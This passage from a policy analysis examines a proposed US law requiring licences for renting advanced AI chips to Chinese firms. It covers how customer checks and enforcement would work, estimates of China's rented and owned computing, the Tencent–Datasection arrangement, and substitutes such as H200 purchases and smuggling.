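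The uncertainty may cost providers more than the paperwork. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan, so a provider could invest in a data centre and find halfway through the contract that its main tenant needs a licence. Tan also suggests that Washington could use the new authority to bargain by threatening restrictions it never imposes. That threat would give providers a reason to avoid Chinese tenants or charge them more. The uncertainty is a better argument for Oracle than the claim that the bill is a ban, because it holds even if BIS never acts. Clear thresholds in the law would reduce the uncertainty, but neither text has them.

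The bill would add less cost now than it would have when Glueck wrote, because the November 2026 rule already covers many of the large overseas arrangements. The new costs would come mainly from rentals the rule leaves out and, under the House text, possibly from foreign customers with no connection to China.

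## Whether limits on rented computing could be enforced, and how much they would cut off

A licence requirement for rented computing works only if somebody knows who the customer is, and neither version of the bill makes anyone responsible for finding out. FDD Action thinks cloud providers will have to run know-your-customer checks. Tan expects providers to do most of the vetting because BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments.

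In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) write that export control has mostly meant blocking or allowing individual shipments. Controlling remote access would instead mean supervising how customers accumulate and use computing over time. A chip seller can check the buyer before shipping, but a cloud company would have to keep checking for as long as the customer stays.

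### What a provider would have to do

Identifying the customer should be easy for the largest rentals, because renting thousands of AI chips for several years requires contracts and bank transfers. It is harder for small accounts opened online. In both cases, someone other than the named customer may be using the machines.

The provider would then have to find out who owns the customer. Chip exporters already face this problem, because the chip rules cover subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies in any country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace "ultimate beneficial ownership" for that reason.

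Shell companies can hide an owner, but even an ordinary subsidiary can be hard to recognise. Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a company that deals in AI computing in Southeast Asia. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the records show about $13.3 billion in contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025. They often mention Apex Enterprise Solutions, which has agreements for Nvidia Blackwell systems and for computing capacity through 2028. Apex is Alibaba's Singapore unit, but a provider could not tell that from the name.

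Resellers make this harder. A data-centre owner may lease machines to a cloud company that rents them to an intermediary, and each company may know only its direct customer. Even the direct customer can be an affiliate of the provider. The Megaspeed records include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between the company's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. BIS could make every company in the chain contractually require its customers to carry out the same checks, but the checks could still fail if one company was careless.

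Providers can measure how much computing a customer uses more easily than they can tell what it is for. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers can monitor and limit the amount through standard billing practices. Tan writes that providers have the technical means to monitor customers' work but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. A rule based on quantity, like the November 2026 rule, is therefore easier to follow than one based on whether a customer is training a model. But the November 2026 rule also exempts recommender systems, and applying that exemption requires someone to know what the chips are doing.

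Customers can also get around quantity limits by dividing work among several rentals. Some members of IST's working group thought that if a sensitive job could be split across roughly ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower than the job size policymakers want to catch. Providers might then have to compare behaviour across accounts, and most of the people they examined would be lawful users such as researchers and start-ups. Other members replied that typical research and commercial work uses so much less computing than frontier training that a well-chosen threshold could still avoid affecting it.

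The November threshold is already low enough to account for a good deal of splitting. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has reportedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. If the chips are B200s, their combined computing power is still about seven times the threshold.

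A provider that finds a large customer with a Chinese parent would have to apply for a licence or refuse the customer. Refusing is quicker and carries less legal risk, so the rules could cut off harmless customers without BIS rejecting any applications. The provider would also have to keep records for BIS to inspect. Ordinary billing records would show who paid and how much computing they bought, but not what they did with it.

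### The cloud industry's objections in 2024

Commerce proposed customer checks in January 2024, in a draft rule that would have required US infrastructure providers and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule's main aim was to stop hackers from renting American servers.

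The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and ten other trade associations, including ITI and the US Chamber of Commerce, objected in a joint letter that April. They argued that criminals would not give their real names, and that collecting personal data would make foreign customers, especially in Europe, distrust American providers. They also called the reporting requirement impractical because providers "do not readily have access" to information such as customers' AI training practices.

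This last claim is compatible with what Heim and Egan say about billing. A provider can see that a customer has kept 5,000 chips busy for three months, even if it doesn't know what ran on them. The objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to report training than against a limit on how much computing a customer can rent.

The argument about false names also applies less well to AI chips. In separate comments for the Chamber, Voci (2024) described attackers who use prepaid cards, stolen credentials and temporary servers, and who move on within hours or minutes. A company that needs thousands of chips for years cannot operate this way, although it can still use another company to hide its identity.

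Voci's comparison with banking is harder to rebut. Banks can check customers because governments and financial firms have built shared international standards for it. The cloud industry has none, and he wrote that foreign providers generally do not verify identity. He expected American providers to need entirely new compliance teams, which small companies could least afford. At a minimum, he wanted Commerce to limit the checks to customers from countries of concern or to exempt close allies. The Senate text has a similar limit, though providers would still have to identify the customers it covers.

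Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025. In 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still listed the customer checks as something Commerce could implement.

### BIS's capacity and the Cloud Security Act

BIS would have to review licence applications, audit providers and investigate those that did not apply. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as evidence that BIS already has too few resources for hardware controls alone. ITI similarly argued in its 2025 letter that Congress should make sure BIS can enforce its existing controls before changing the system. Besides the $122 million budget increase, ITI asked for better staffing and closer work between BIS and the intelligence agencies.

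Tang and Tran ask whether US intelligence agencies are now in the best position to make enforcement credible, since the controls increasingly depend on timely and detailed information. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. He thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. If so, the agencies have the best legal access to the data centres that Chinese customers use least. Blocking those customers would also end whatever the agencies learn from them.

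Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its chips are in. This is useful against smuggling but would do little to enforce limits on renting, because rented chips are usually where their owners say they are.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar announced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026, and U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) records its introduction four days later as H.R. 9546. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). US law generally prohibits cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, a problem the trade associations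 had raised in 2024.

Accounts conflict over whether the bill would impose requirements on cloud providers or rely on voluntary reporting. Moolenaar said in the same press release that it "will require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) likewise reported, citing the text, that it would require know-your-customer rules for US cloud companies. Voluntary reporting would help mainly with providers that already want to report. A company with a large Chinese customer has a financial reason not to look for problems, and a foreign provider may not be subject to the US privacy law that the bill would relax.

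### How much computing China rents

IAPS cites a minimum of 670,000 H100-equivalents of rented US computing, which would raise China's access to AI computing by about 60% in 2026. This implies that China has about 1.1 million without renting. The estimate comes from King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), a post in The Substrate, which puts the rented amount between 670,000 and about 9 million.

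The upper figure is a ceiling that Chinese companies would reach only if they rented every chip available for rent in the world. King starts with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the main American chip designers sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. She then subtracts the computing that cloud companies have set aside for leading US AI labs, which leaves about 11 million. Further work on the smaller buyers lowers the total to about 9 million.

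The lower figure comes from journalists' reports of Chinese companies renting from particular providers. King thinks the true amount is probably near it, if the reports are accurate. Unreported deals would raise the total. But some of the capacity King discusses is not yet available, so the figure may overstate what Chinese companies use today.

ChinaTalk used a different method and reached a somewhat higher number. It assigned ranges of possible sizes to known projects, the largest of which was a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then sampled from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of totals. ChinaTalk also estimated China's other sources of computing.

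| Source of China's AI computing | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents without rentals, well above the 1.1 million that IAPS's 60% figure implies. King's 670,000 would add 37% to ChinaTalk's total, or 49% if smuggled chips are left out. The 60% figure therefore depends as much on the estimate of what China owns as on the estimate of what it rents.

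In a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare results until they had finished. Their agreement gives some support to the total but very little to the rented share, and Corvino warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

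ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of network delays over long distances. This probably overstates the problem, since training needs fast connections between the chips in a cluster but not between the cluster and engineers in China. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

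### Tencent's chips in Japan and Australia

The best-known rental is Tencent's arrangement with the Japanese provider Datasection. Supporters of the bill cite 15,000 Blackwell chips, but the Financial Times, as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, reported contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one customer for "a significant portion" of that number. Its sources identified the customer as Tencent, connected to Datasection through a third party. The chips are mainly in Japan and Australia.

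Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied "I don't say yes; I don't say no" when asked about Tencent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China’s Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. The contract runs for three years with optional extensions, according to a report carried by Webull.

If all 15,000 chips were B200s rented to Tencent, they would provide as much computing power as about 34,000 H100s, or 5% of King's lower estimate of 670,000.

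Datasection's chips are subject to US law even though the company is not American. The EAR cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule keeps this provision in force worldwide for advanced chips. The rule also removes an exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, so the chips remain controlled even inside a foreign-made server.

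Both versions of the bill could cover the arrangement more directly. The House text would let BIS require a licence from Datasection or Tencent, while the Senate text would apply only if Tencent rents bare machines. The third party's involvement would not change how the law applies, but it could make it harder to prove that Datasection knew who was using the chips.

BIS would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the United States, but it could deny that company more chips. This is a serious threat to Datasection, which plans to build data centres with more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. It would be a weaker threat to a provider that already has all the chips it wants.

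### What a working control would change

An effective control would cut off Chinese companies' main legal access to Nvidia's newest chips. The data centres would keep their computing capacity and could look for other tenants. Finding them may be difficult in Malaysia. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reported that Malaysian projects dependent on Chinese demand were particularly exposed to the November rule.

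Chinese companies could replace some of the rented computing they lost by buying H200s, if the US and Chinese governments let them. investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) reported on 31 May that the US had cleared about ten Chinese firms as buyers. King gives the reported limit as 75,000 chips per customer. Ten firms buying up to the limit would have 750,000 H200s, each with about the same raw processing speed as an H100. That is more than King's lower estimate of what China rents, and almost three-quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate.

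But by the end of May, suppliers had delivered none of these chips, because Beijing had not approved the purchases. Tang and Tran describe reports that China was allowing some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips. H200s are also a generation behind the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies rent, so the two may not be equally useful even when they amount to the same number of H100-equivalents.

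The H200 policy also weakens enforcement. A provider in Malaysia can cut off a tenant that breaks its licence conditions, but the US government cannot cut off access to a cluster in Shanghai. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* concludes that BIS has "almost zero leverage" once the chips are in China, and IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calls it nearly impossible to verify who is using them. If tighter cloud rules led Chinese companies to buy H200s instead, the United States would know less about what they were doing.

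Smuggling is another substitute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, almost the same as King's figure for rentals. Tang and Tran expect tighter cloud rules to increase demand for smuggled chips, though these come without Nvidia's support and may be hard to run in large clusters.

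Much of the rented computing in these estimates is in Southeast Asia, where the November 2026 rule already applies. Less is known about rentals in the United States, which the rule doesn't appear to cover. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent there too, and he expects more of them to try to if Washington restricts only foreign data centres. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese-headquartered companies, and none would say.
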